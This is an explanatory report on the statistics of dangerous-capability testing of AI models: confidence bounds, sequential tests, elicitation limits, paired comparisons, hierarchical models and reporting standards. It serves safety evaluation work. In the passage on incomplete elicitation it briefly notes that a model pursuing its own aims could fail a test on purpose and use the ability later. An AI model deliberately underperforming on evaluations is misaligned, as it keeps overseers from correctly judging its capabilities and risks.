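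The rules also give developers different incentives. Under the upper-bound rule, a model is cleared on a ten-item suite only if it solves no more than one item. On a 160-item suite, it can solve up to 69, or 43%, and still be cleared. A developer who wants to clear a harmless model therefore has a reason to write more items. Under the lower-bound rule, a model is flagged on a ten-item suite only if it solves at least nine, so a developer who would rather not find a dangerous capability has a reason to keep the suite short.

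A developer can also combine the rules and treat scores between 15 and 25 as inconclusive. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a study of error guarantees for automated decisions, similarly classifies promises as kept, broken or undetermined. When 2,000 simulated draws left a case undetermined, the study reran it with 10,000. A safety tester can rarely get five times as many items. To have an 80% chance of clearing a model whose true rate is 40%, the tester would need about 150 items.

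### Stopping early and testing several capabilities

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, state the upper-bound rule as a one-sided hypothesis test. The tester assumes that the model's true rate is at or above the threshold, and concludes that it is below only if a success count as low as the one observed would be unlikely under that assumption. The two researchers argue that developers often show that a model can do something but rarely give rigorous evidence that it can't.

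A reanalysis of published data found that several widely cited evaluations reporting an absent capability were underpowered for the thresholds their policy claims implied. The table of zero scores shows how this can happen. If a policy treats a 5% success rate as dangerous, a ten-item suite can't support a claim of safety, because the upper bound on the success rate is 26% even when the model fails all ten items.

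They also offer a sequential version, in which the tester looks at the results after every trial and stops as soon as they are clear enough. It uses the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose the line is 50% and the tester wants to recognise models with a true rate of 30%. The tester keeps a running ratio that starts at 1:

- Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4.
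- Each success multiplies it by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

The tester clears the model when the ratio reaches 16 and stops without clearing it when the ratio falls to about 0.2. With these limits, a model with a 50% success rate has about a 5% chance of being cleared, and a model with a 30% success rate has about an 80% chance. Nine straight failures are enough to clear a model. A model with a 30% success rate needs roughly 25 items on average, compared with 40 in the fixed test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the average saving in items at up to 40% when the capability is absent.

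Early stopping reduces the number of runs but doesn't make the test more sensitive. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves that no rule limited to n trials can clear safe models more often than the best fixed test of n trials with the same error rate. The developer still has to write the full suite, since a test may need all of it. Early stopping is therefore most useful for agent tasks in which each attempt takes hours. The items have to come in random order, because a suite that starts with its hardest challenges would clear almost any model.

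A tester who checks the results after each item needs limits designed for repeated looks. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% fails the first five items 3% of the time, which is enough to bring an ordinary 95% upper bound below 50%, and every later item would give that model another chance to be cleared by luck. A confidence sequence is also safe, because its intervals stay valid whenever the tester decides to stop. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) builds one for a new model's ability on a fixed set of questions, using earlier models' results. The sequence applies only to that set, so it doesn't cover the error from the choice of items.

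Testing more capabilities creates more chances to clear a dangerous one by mistake. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive, divides the allowed error rate by the number of capabilities. With five capabilities, an overall limit of 5% becomes 1% per test. To be cleared, a model can then solve at most 12 of 40 items instead of 14, and ruling out a true success rate of 5% takes 90 straight failures instead of 59. Their other correction, due to Simes, tests the strongest result against a 1% limit, the next strongest against 2%, and so on up to 5%, so it is easier to satisfy when several results are strong.

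Whether a developer needs either correction depends on how it uses the results. If passing the hacking test removes the hacking safeguards regardless of the biology results, five tests give five separate chances of a serious mistake. If the developer releases the model only when it passes all five tests, no correction is necessary, because a model with a dangerous capability would pass the test for that capability at most 5% of the time.

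### How much a clean result should change a decision

A 5% error rate is a convention, and nothing about hacking or biology makes it the right one. Kaur replaces it with a calculation based on the cost of each mistake. The starting point is the likelihood ratio of a clean result, meaning a test with no successes:

likelihood ratio = ( (1 − p_high) / (1 − p_low) )^n

Let p_high be a dangerous rate and p_low an acceptable one. The probability of a clean result at p_high, divided by its probability at p_low, gives a ratio. Multiplying the odds that the model is dangerous by this ratio gives the odds after a clean test. In Kaur's example of 520 prompts, a clean result cuts the odds by a factor of about 14 if the two rates are 1% and 0.5%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the odds fall by only about 23%.

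Now let L be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let O be the odds of danger before the test. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × O)

Suppose a 5% success rate would be dangerous, 2.5% would be acceptable, the two are equally likely before testing, and a wrongful release is 100 times as bad as a delay. To justify release, the probability of the test result at a 5% success rate, divided by its probability at 2.5%, has to be 0.01 or less. Forty failures with no successes give a ratio of 0.35, and the developer would need 178. If the developer had put the odds of danger at one to nine before testing, 93 would be enough. The formula makes the reasoning explicit, but it also lets a confident developer justify a smaller test, so outsiders would need to see the initial odds as well as the result.

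The required number of trials also depends on the success rate the tester considers acceptable. *Limits of Statistical Assurance* warns that sample sizes for a count of zero successes and for a likelihood-ratio test aren't interchangeable. Ruling out a 5% success rate takes 59 straight failures by counting, but 73 if the tester requires a likelihood ratio of 0.05 against an acceptable rate of 1%.

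For sufficiently rare events, the formula requires more trials than anyone can run. Kaur assumes a ceiling of 100,000 independent trials. With even odds, a cost ratio of 100 and an acceptable rate half the dangerous one, a clean result can't justify release if the dangerous rate is below about 0.009%, or one in 11,000. Kaur concludes that developers should then stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Agent tests reach this limit at much higher rates. If a developer can complete at most 1,000 independent runs, a clean result can't justify release when the dangerous rate is below about 0.9%.

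Kaur's paper is about how often a model gives a harmful answer to a bad request, while a capability test measures what the model can do. The same arithmetic applies to both because both kinds of test count successes in independent trials. But a refusal, which is a good result in a test for harmful outputs, leaves it unclear in a capability test whether the model could have done the task. The relevant rates also differ. A harmful answer to one request in 10,000 matters when millions of people use a model, whereas many capability thresholds lie between 20% and 80%, where even 40 items can be enough for a clear result. Very low rates matter for capabilities mainly when an attacker can easily retry.

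Kaur's advice to use a positive control is even more important for capabilities. A positive control is a model known to have the capability, and it shows how often the test finds a capability that is present. If a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If the campaign still succeeds against 90% of dangerous models but also against 85% of acceptable ones, the factor is only 1.5. A campaign in which an expert writes 100 prompts, adapting each to the last answer, counts as one trial because the prompts are not independent.

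### Estimating success rates too low to observe

Ruling out a success rate of one in 10,000 by direct testing takes almost 30,000 failures. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to estimate such rates from far fewer runs. They divided a long task into milestones and started the agent at each one, as if it had already completed the earlier ones. They estimated the success rate for the whole task as roughly the product of the success rates at the milestones.

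Suppose a task has two milestones and a model passes each 5% of the time, so it completes the task once in 400 attempts on average. A hundred full attempts would produce no successes 78% of the time. A hundred attempts at each milestone would produce about five successes at each, and would reduce the standard error of the estimated completion rate from 0.5 percentage points to 0.16. The two methods use similar amounts of compute, because each milestone attempt covers only part of the task.

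Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on ten multi-step tasks that the models of the time could sometimes finish. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and 100 times per milestone. The true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on only one task when success required passing every milestone in order. It fell outside on seven of the ten when any run with the right final answer counted as a success, and the method consistently underestimated the models' success rates.

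The product underestimates success because it leaves out successes by other routes. An agent can skip a milestone, complete two in a different order or solve the problem in a way nobody planned for. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which suit the method, so the bias is probably larger for open-ended work such as breaking into a network. An underestimate is the dangerous kind of error when the aim is to rule a capability out.

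Phuong and colleagues had a fallback for milestones the model never passed. An expert looks at several possible next actions, sorted by how probable the model considers them, and picks the first that seems to make progress. Picking the action in position i multiplies the estimated success rate by

1 / ( i(i + 1) )

This factor is ½ even when the model's first choice is right, so a model that completes all ten steps of a task without help would get an estimate of about 0.1%. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were far too low on every task and showed little relation to the true rates. The amount of expert help may still be a useful sign of progress, but it doesn't measure the probability that the model will succeed.

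*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) revisits one of the original results. Two early Gemini models had failed all ten runs at each of four milestones in a task that involved implementing a research paper. Phuong and colleagues put the chance of completing the whole task in one attempt below one in 2,700.

The new analysis uses the same 40 failures to estimate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. If the model passed each milestone 8.8% of the time, it would fail all 40 runs 2.5% of the time. At that pass rate, its chance of passing four milestones in a row would be about one in 17,000, so the risk of at least one success stays below 1% for up to 166 complete attempts. Forty failures at the whole task would only have shown, at the same confidence, that a single attempt succeeds less than 8.8% of the time. Splitting the task into milestones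 therefore lowered the upper bound on a single attempt's success rate by a factor of about 1,500.

Almost all of that improvement comes from assumptions. The result of 166 attempts holds if every failure sends the agent back to the start. But the agent might keep its progress, as an intruder with a foothold in a network might. If each try at a single milestone is counted separately, the same record then guarantees a risk below 1% for only ten tries, compared with 185 when every failure means starting over.

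Success at each milestone must also be independent of success at the others. If a hidden factor decides whether the whole campaign goes well, such as whether the model hits on the right plan at the start, passing four milestones may be no less likely than passing one. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say that the milestone tests check none of these assumptions, including the assumption that an agent starting from a prepared position performs like one that got there on its own. The calculation is most useful for comparing assumptions, and it would be unwise to release a model based on the 166.

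### When the test didn't bring out the ability

All these bounds assume that the trials are independent. If a model always passes or fails the three questions about each laboratory procedure together, 60 failures count as only 20, and the upper bound is 14% instead of just under 5%.

Ruling a capability out also assumes full elicitation, meaning that the prompts, tools and computing budget bring out everything the model can do. Incomplete elicitation can cause a much larger error than sampling does. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites tests in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could retry. Adding a thousand items to the first test would have made the 5% estimate very precise, but it would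 not have shown what the model could do with better software.

Computing budgets can have a similar effect. The UK AI Security Institute varied the number of tokens its test agents could use. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the institute's hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. No number of failures with a budget of 2.5 million tokens could have ruled out that a model would complete the attack with a larger one.

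AISI is therefore trying to find the token budget beyond which models stop solving more tasks. A score of zero at that budget is much better evidence that a model lacks a capability than a zero at a budget where extra tokens still help. The necessary budget varies by subject. On a set of healthcare questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, and AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work.

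How refusals are scored can also change whether a capability is ruled out. Astra's score of 38 out of 60 on OpenAI's tacit-knowledge suite has an upper bound of about 74%, below the 80% threshold. If refusals count as successes, even the lower bound is just above 80%, so sampling error can't account for the difference between the two results.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish only lower limits on what a model can do, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation is complete. That is logically right, but a developer worried about misuse only has to show that likely attackers couldn't get more out of the model than the developer's own testers did. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, for example if testers have a version without safety training and nobody steals the model. They consider the problem much worse for a model that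 pursues its own aims, since it could fail a test on purpose and use the ability later.

AISI considers an argument from inability good evidence for systems with low enough capabilities, but says confidence in it should fall as results approach the threshold. A model that scores 2% against a threshold of 50% would need much better elicitation to cross it, while a model at 35% might need only a better prompt.

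### Doubt about Astra in August 2026

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level for Astra, a model still in development. It had not yet concluded that Astra met the definition of that level, but it paused internal work with the model where that work did not meet stricter security requirements.

This applies the upper-bound rule by judgement, without a calculated interval. An interval would have been difficult to calculate because the definition covers attacks on "many" well-protected systems and gives no rate. If "many" meant 5% of such systems, ruling the capability out would take 59 independent failures. If each attempt took 29 hours, as Astra's first browser attack did, that would require about 1,700 hours of expert-supervised runs, on more hardened targets than OpenAI describes testing.

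Showing that a model had a dangerous capability took much less evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. One of the tests it describes, the newer version of ExploitBench, has only 20 items, so failing all of them would have left an upper bound of 14% on the model's success rate. But during the test Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws, which is direct evidence of the capability and needs no confidence interval.

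The caution delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks. If later tests had shown the model to be below the threshold, that delay would have been for a false alarm. If OpenAI had waited for proof that Astra was above the threshold, the model would have spent another 25 days under the controls for the High level.

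## Getting more precision from the same items

Reducing a test to one average discards much of what the developer recorded, such as which items each model solved and how far it got on the rest. Several methods use this information to reduce sampling error without adding items. Each requires an extra assumption, which is hard to check with only 40 items.

### Comparing two models item by item

Suppose an old model and a new one take the same 40 items. Both solve 15, neither solves 18, only the new model solves six, and only the old model solves one. The score rises from 16 to 21, a gain of 12.5 percentage points. A paired comparison depends on the seven items where the models' results differ, because the other 33 don't show which model is better.

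Miller gives the variance of the difference between two scores on the same n items:

variance = ( Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B) ) / n

Here s_A and s_B are the two models' results on an item. Their covariance, Cov, is positive if the models tend to solve the same items. The formula for separate samples omits this term. In the example, the models' results have a correlation of 0.67, and including the covariance lowers the standard error of the difference from about 11 points to 6.4.

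With the normal approximation, the 95% interval for the gain then runs from almost exactly 0 to 25 points, for a p-value of 0.05. But seven items are too few for a bell curve. An exact test treats them as seven flips of a fair coin, because each would be equally likely to favor either model if the two were equally good. The chance of a split at least as uneven as six to one is

p = 2 × (7 + 1) / 2⁷ = 0.125

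The gain is therefore not significant. If the new model lost no items, a gain of six would be significant (p = 0.03). If it lost one, it would need to gain eight. These are net gains of 15 and 17.5 percentage points, compared with the 22 needed with two separate samples.

Wang measured the benefit of pairing on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many tests, the variance of the paired difference was about the same as the variance of one model's score. Pairing therefore halves the variance, which is as good as doubling the number of items. (Miller works through a case with a correlation of 0.5 and puts the reduction at a third, but the formula gives a half for the same numbers.)

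Pairing helps even more when combined with repeated runs. Wang calculates that on a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing, and by 8 points with it. Also averaging over many runs lowers this to between 2 and 4 points, because most of the error left after pairing is noise between runs.

Pairing could also settle some close results on hacking tests. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested several models on 285 capture-the-flag challenges. GPT-5.5 scored 70.5%, with a standard error of 2.7 points, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 65.6%, with a standard error of 2.8. If we treat these as separate samples, the 95% interval for the 4.9-point gap runs from −3 to +13 points. In a paired analysis, the gap would be statistically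 significant if the two models' results had a correlation of at least 0.6 across challenges.

A paired comparison requires both models' results on every item, under the same conditions, so a rival's published average is not enough. Pairing helps less when the models have different strengths, because they agree on fewer items, and it doesn't help determine whether a single model has crossed a threshold. Related items are still a problem. If all six items that the new model gained concern the same two laboratory procedures, the evidence is closer to two wins than to six. Miller gives a clustered version of the paired formula for such cases.

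### Credit for part of an attack

Partial credit gives a model points for completing some of the steps in a task. AISI uses it for "The Last Ones", the 32-step network attack described earlier. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over its ten runs. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, never finished but completed 16 steps on average. If AISI had counted only finished attacks, Opus 4.6 would have scored the same as a model that failed at the first step.

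The next table shows when step scores help. It assumes that all 32 steps are equally hard and that a run ends at the first failure. The last column shows how many runs, scored only as finished or unfinished, would estimate the success rate per step as precisely as one run scored by steps.

| Success per step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing | Pass-or-fail runs equal to one run scored by steps |
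|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% | 25 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% | 2.4 |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% | 1.2 |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% | 1.0 |

Partial credit adds a lot of precision for weak models but almost none once a model finishes about half its runs. Ten runs is still a small sample. If real runs varied as much as this simple statistical model implies, the six-step gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 would have a standard error of about five steps.

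Early steps may also poorly predict whether a model can finish. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a test of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. If the attack had ended at step 10, the two models would have looked equally capable. AISI adds that such results don't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan.

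ExploitBench shows the same problem. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32% for partial progress, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws. The strongest models reached it on 20 flaws on average. If a threshold concerns working attacks, the relevant result is zero out of 41, which gives an upper bound of 7% on the success rate. The 32% is better for tracking how quickly models are approaching that outcome.

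Partial credit also makes it easy to understate the error. CAISI had earlier given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. This standard error and those of the three other models in the same table match the binomial formula for 1,968 independent results (16 steps on 41 flaws over three attempts). If CAISI did pool the steps this way, it made the pooling mistake described earlier, and its standard errors are too small. If scores typically differ by 20 points from flaw to flaw, the correct standard error is about 3 points. GLM-5.2's score rose by 2.6 points between the two reports, or nearly three of CAISI's standard errors, although both used the same 41 flaws. A change in the setup may explain part of the rise.

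Developers also have to decide how much each step is worth. *Don't Pass@k* offers a Bayesian method that sorts each result into one of several categories and gives an interval for any choice of weights. The interval doesn't account for disagreement about the weights.

### Borrowing strength from related results

A 40-item suite might cover four topics with ten items each. Scoring each topic separately gives very wide intervals, and pooling all 40 items hides any differences between topics. A hierarchical model is a compromise. It assumes that the topics' true rates come from a common distribution, and estimates that distribution and the individual rates together:

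log( p_g / (1 − p_g) ) ~ Normal( μ, σ² )

Here p_g is the model's true rate on topic g, μ sets the average and σ is the typical spread between topics. The left side is the log odds of success, which can take any value, so the estimated rates always stay between 0 and 100%. The fewer items a topic has, the further its estimate moves from its own score toward the overall average. Statisticians call this partial pooling, or shrinkage.

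*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents AISI's software for such models. It can include several levels at once, such as AI models, subjects, benchmarks within a subject, and single tasks. The analyst chooses prior distributions for quantities such as μ and σ, and the software then draws thousands of plausible combinations of values. The interval is the narrowest range that holds 95% of the draws.

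In the first of three worked examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated scores were 47% on coding (interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (interval 83% to 85%). A plain average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most test reasoning. The hierarchical model estimated overall performance as midway between the two subject scores, with an interval wide enough to include both.

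The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. The hierarchical model showed clear differences on the same two benchmarks as ordinary significance tests did. Sharing information across benchmarks makes little difference when each one has plenty of data, and here the smallest had 257 questions and the others had at least 1,000.

The third example is closer to a dangerous-capability test. Four AI models attempted each of the 165 tasks in GAIA about ten times, with two of the models tested at several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks, a model either always succeeded or always failed. A beta-binomial statistical model, which gives each task its own success rate, fitted this pattern better than an ordinary binomial one. More reasoning helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but it didn't clearly help o1 on the hardest tasks.

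Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, but all three of their examples have thousands of results. A later paper, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, tests the method with less data. The method's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. This is encouraging, but a stable estimate isn't necessarily accurate, because an estimate that comes mostly from the prior will also barely change when data are removed.

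### How much the prior decides

With few items, the prior for σ largely determines how far the estimates shrink. The table illustrates this with the earlier suite, in which a model solved seven, five, four and two of the ten challenges from each of four competitions. It shows the most probable solve rates for the model's best and worst competitions under different values of σ, with the average fixed at 45%.

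| Assumed spread between competitions (σ) | Seven of ten solved | Two of ten solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 36% |
| 1.0 | 63% | 28% |
| No pooling | 70% | 20% |

Four competitions provide little information about the right value of σ, so the analyst's choice could move the first estimate by 17 points. In their first two examples, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior under which the spread between subjects is probably around 0.1 or less. They call their priors mildly informative, and with thousands of questions, the data easily outweighed this one. With ten items per group, the same prior would shrink the estimated differences between groups almost to zero.

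Luettgau and colleagues reply that readers can at least criticize a prior that is written down, and that assuming every score is equally likely is often unreasonable. They recommend simulating results from the prior to check that they look plausible. For a small suite, developers should also repeat the analysis with other priors and publish the range of estimates.

Priors based on earlier models are riskier in a safety test. Luettgau and colleagues suggest storing estimates from past evaluations as priors for new ones. Suppose the last model solved 20 of 40 items, and a developer uses that result as a Beta(20, 20) prior for its successor. If the successor solves nine out of ten new items, the estimate of its true solve rate is 58%, compared with 83% under a uniform prior. The stored prior makes the estimate more precise if the models are similar, but it hides a jump in capability, which is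 what the test is supposed to detect.

Their rule for declaring two models equivalent is also unsafe for small suites. It treats two models as equal if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. A model that solves 5 of 10 items has a Jeffreys interval of 22% to 78%, which contains the whole interval for a model that solves 280 of 400. These models would count as equal under the rule, despite scores of 50% and 70%. An interval for the difference between the scores would show that ten items are too few to tell whether the models are equivalent.

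The choice of statistical model can matter as much as the prior. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses five methods to estimate how much of the variation in agent scores comes from different sources. For a small version of SWE-bench Verified, the estimated share due to the agent ranges from 7% to 65% across the methods.

### Calibrated difficulty and adaptive tests

Earlier models' results also show how hard each item is. The NIST report by Keller and colleagues recommends generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty together with each AI model's ability. NIST's *New Report*, an official summary, describes a trial with 22 AI models on three general benchmarks. For performance on the wider population of similar questions, the mixed model gave roughly the same scores as a simple average but narrower intervals. It needs more assumptions, though analysts can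 check some of them against the data.

The mixed model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about small tables of data and one about logical arguments. They were more consistent on each table question than on the logic problems, but their performance varied more between table questions. Extra runs would therefore improve precision more on the logic problems, while extra questions would improve it more on the tables. Arawjo notes, and Keller and colleagues acknowledge, that very small benchmarks limit the usefulness of any non-Bayesian method.

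Once a developer knows how difficult each item is, a new model doesn't have to take all of them. An adaptive test starts with an item of medium difficulty, gives a harder one after a success and an easier one after a failure, and updates the estimate of the model's ability each time. Most of the items the model takes are then close to the limit of its ability, where each result is most informative.

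Suppose a large bank of items has difficulties spread evenly from −4 to 4 in log odds, and a model has an ability of 2. To estimate that ability with a standard error of 0.5, a developer would need about 36 items chosen at random, but only 16 items with a difficulty of 2.

A 40-item suite doesn't have 16 items at one difficulty level. If its items are spread evenly over the same range of difficulty, the 16 nearest to the model's ability give a standard error of 0.55, and all 40 give 0.48. Running only those 16 would save 60% of the runs and lose little precision, which is worthwhile when each run takes hours. But adaptive testing can't give a more precise estimate than running the whole suite.

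Calibration requires results from many models, including some whose ability is close to each item's difficulty. If 35 models attempt an item and each has a 50% chance of solving it, the estimated difficulty has a standard error of 0.34. Most models are much too strong or too weak for a given item, so the real error is larger. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, NIST fitted its scale to 35 models and 16 benchmarks. Few developers could gather as much data from a confidential biology suite run only on their own models.

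CAISI already uses calibrated difficulty to estimate scores when test results are incomplete. DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted only some of the capture-the-flag challenges, and CAISI inferred a score of 32% for the full set. For Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI estimated overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so they gave the estimate a wider interval than those for the other models.

These estimates assume that models find the same items hard. CAISI's own results show how badly that can fail:

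| Model | ExploitBench | Capture-the-flag challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are less than 3 points apart on ExploitBench but 22 points apart on the other challenges. If CAISI had tested both models only on ExploitBench, a scale that treats hacking as a single ability would have rated them nearly equal. Kimi K3's overall hacking score has the same weakness, and an interval based only on the number of tasks wouldn't account for it.

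New kinds of models are especially likely to make a calibration inaccurate. If earlier models failed long tasks because they ran out of room for text, the estimated difficulty of those tasks will be very high. A model that uses compaction may solve some of them easily, but an adaptive test might never give it the long tasks if it failed a few short ones first. To catch such errors, developers can include some randomly chosen items in every test and look for unexpected successes and failures.

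### The cost of more items

None of these methods removes the error from sampling only 40 items, so a developer eventually has to consider writing more. The table compares several ways to extend a 40-item suite, using METR's mix of always-solved, never-solved and sometimes-solved items. It assumes a correlation of 0.5 between results on two versions of the same item.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
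|---|---|---|
| 40 items, one run each | 40 | 7.9 points |
| 40 items, ten runs each | 400 | 6.6 points |
| 40 items, ten machine-written versions of each | 400 | 5.9 points |
| 80 independent items, one run each | 80 | 5.6 points |
| 400 independent items, one run each | 400 | 2.5 points |

A language model can rewrite an item in minutes by changing names, numbers or the structure of a program. But versions of the same item form a cluster, so the 400 versions in the table are less useful than 80 independent items, which need only a fifth as many runs. If running the versions is effectively the same as rerunning the original, the correlation between their results rises to two-thirds and the standard error is 6.6 points, no better than running each original item ten times.

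Machine-written versions are more useful for testing whether a model depends on an item's wording. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) runs an agent once on each of 20 equivalent versions of a coding task and measures how much its performance drops. For a fixed number of runs, one run per version gives the most precise estimate. A model that solves a published challenge but fails most equivalent versions has probably memorized the original.

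The best balance between items and runs depends on their costs. For a fixed budget, the standard error is lowest when the number of runs per item is

K = √( (cost of an item / cost of a run) × (V_runs / V_items) )

AISI reports that Opus 4.6 cost about $15 per task on hacking tasks that it always solved. Suppose expert time to write and check each new item costs $1,500. With METR's mix, V_runs is half of V_items, so the best number of runs per item is about seven. A suite of 40 items would then cost about $64,000 and have a standard error of 6.7 points. Halving that error would take another 120 items, at a cost of about $190,000.

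This calculation assigns the whole cost of the suite to one model. If the developer uses the suite for ten models, each model's share of an item's cost is $150, and the best number of runs falls to about two. The same budget per model then pays for far more items, provided the suite stays secret and hard enough through all ten tests.

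## Proposals and rules for reporting error bars

Reporting an error bar takes far less work than writing new items, because the developer already has the results needed to calculate it. Researchers, government bodies and the European Union have all said how developers should report uncertainty. The most specific proposals are not binding, while the EU's rules carry some legal weight but leave most of the statistical choices to the developer.

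### Miller's recommendations and the STREAM standard

Miller, who works at Anthropic, made five recommendations in 2024 for anyone who tests language models:

- Calculate standard errors using the central limit theorem.
- Use clustered standard errors when questions come in related groups.
- Reduce the noise within each question by sampling several answers or by using the model's token probabilities.
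- Compare two models question by question.
- Calculate in advance whether the test has enough questions to detect the difference of interest.

The first recommendation is unreliable for suites with only tens of items, where Wilson or Bayesian intervals work better. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, the tester can remove run noise entirely by recording the probability the model gives to the right answer instead of sampling an answer. This doesn't work for models that reason before answering, so it is of little use for hacking tests.

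Miller also suggests reporting the number of questions beside each score, with the standard error in brackets. The table adapts an example with two invented models.

| Test | Questions | Model A | Model B | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 65.5% (0.7) | 63.0% (0.7) | +2.5 (0.7) | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 83.6% (3.2) | 86.7% (3.0) | −3.1 (2.1) | −7.2 to +1.0 |
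| MGSM | 2,500 in 250 clusters | 75.3% (1.6) | 78.0% (1.5) | −2.7 (1.7) | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Model B scores higher on two of the three tests, but only Model A's lead on MATH is statistically significant. If the developer had ignored the clusters in MGSM, each model's standard error would have been 0.9 points, and Model B's lead would have looked significant.

STREAM is a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out its 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. A system card earns half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for meeting all of it. Several criteria concern sampling error:

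- **Items.** The card has to state how many different items the model took. If these were part of a longer test, full credit also requires the length of that test and how the developer chose the items.
- **Intervals.** The minimum is a suitable measure of uncertainty, such as a standard error or a confidence interval with its confidence level.
- **Runs.** The number of runs is necessary only for full credit.
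- **Human scores.** If the card compares the model with people, full credit requires a measure of uncertainty for their score as well.

STREAM sets no minimum number of items, doesn't require significance tests, and lets the developer decide which measure of uncertainty is suitable. One of its example answers gives a score of 47.3% from ten runs, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%, or 5.2 points either way. Another gives the same score with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If that is the spread between runs, the average of ten runs has a 95% interval of about 5.1 points either way, so the interval in the first answer seems to cover only variation between runs. A developer who copied that answer would get full credit for an interval that leaves out the error from the choice of items, which is usually larger.

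STREAM also doesn't cover hacking tests, although McCaslin and colleagues think extending it to them would be easy, and it isn't designed for trials with human participants. It grades only the reporting, so a bad test can get a perfect score if the developer describes it fully.

### Government guidance and the EU code

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests, AI 800-2, and took comments until March 31, 2026. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST explains that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI tests are only beginning to emerge. The guidance is voluntary, as researchers also note in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). In November, NIST requested comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven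 Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much better people perform with a model's help.

Other official guidance is more general. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) advises evaluators to report uncertainty, limitations and possible sources of error. A best-practice document by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes the interpretation of results and tests of agents, though many of its practices apply to agent tests.

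The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a binding rule. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act, which is law (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can also comply in other ways, and the Commission could begin enforcement on August 2, 2026. The experts who led the drafting expected the safety rules to apply to only about five to 15 companies.

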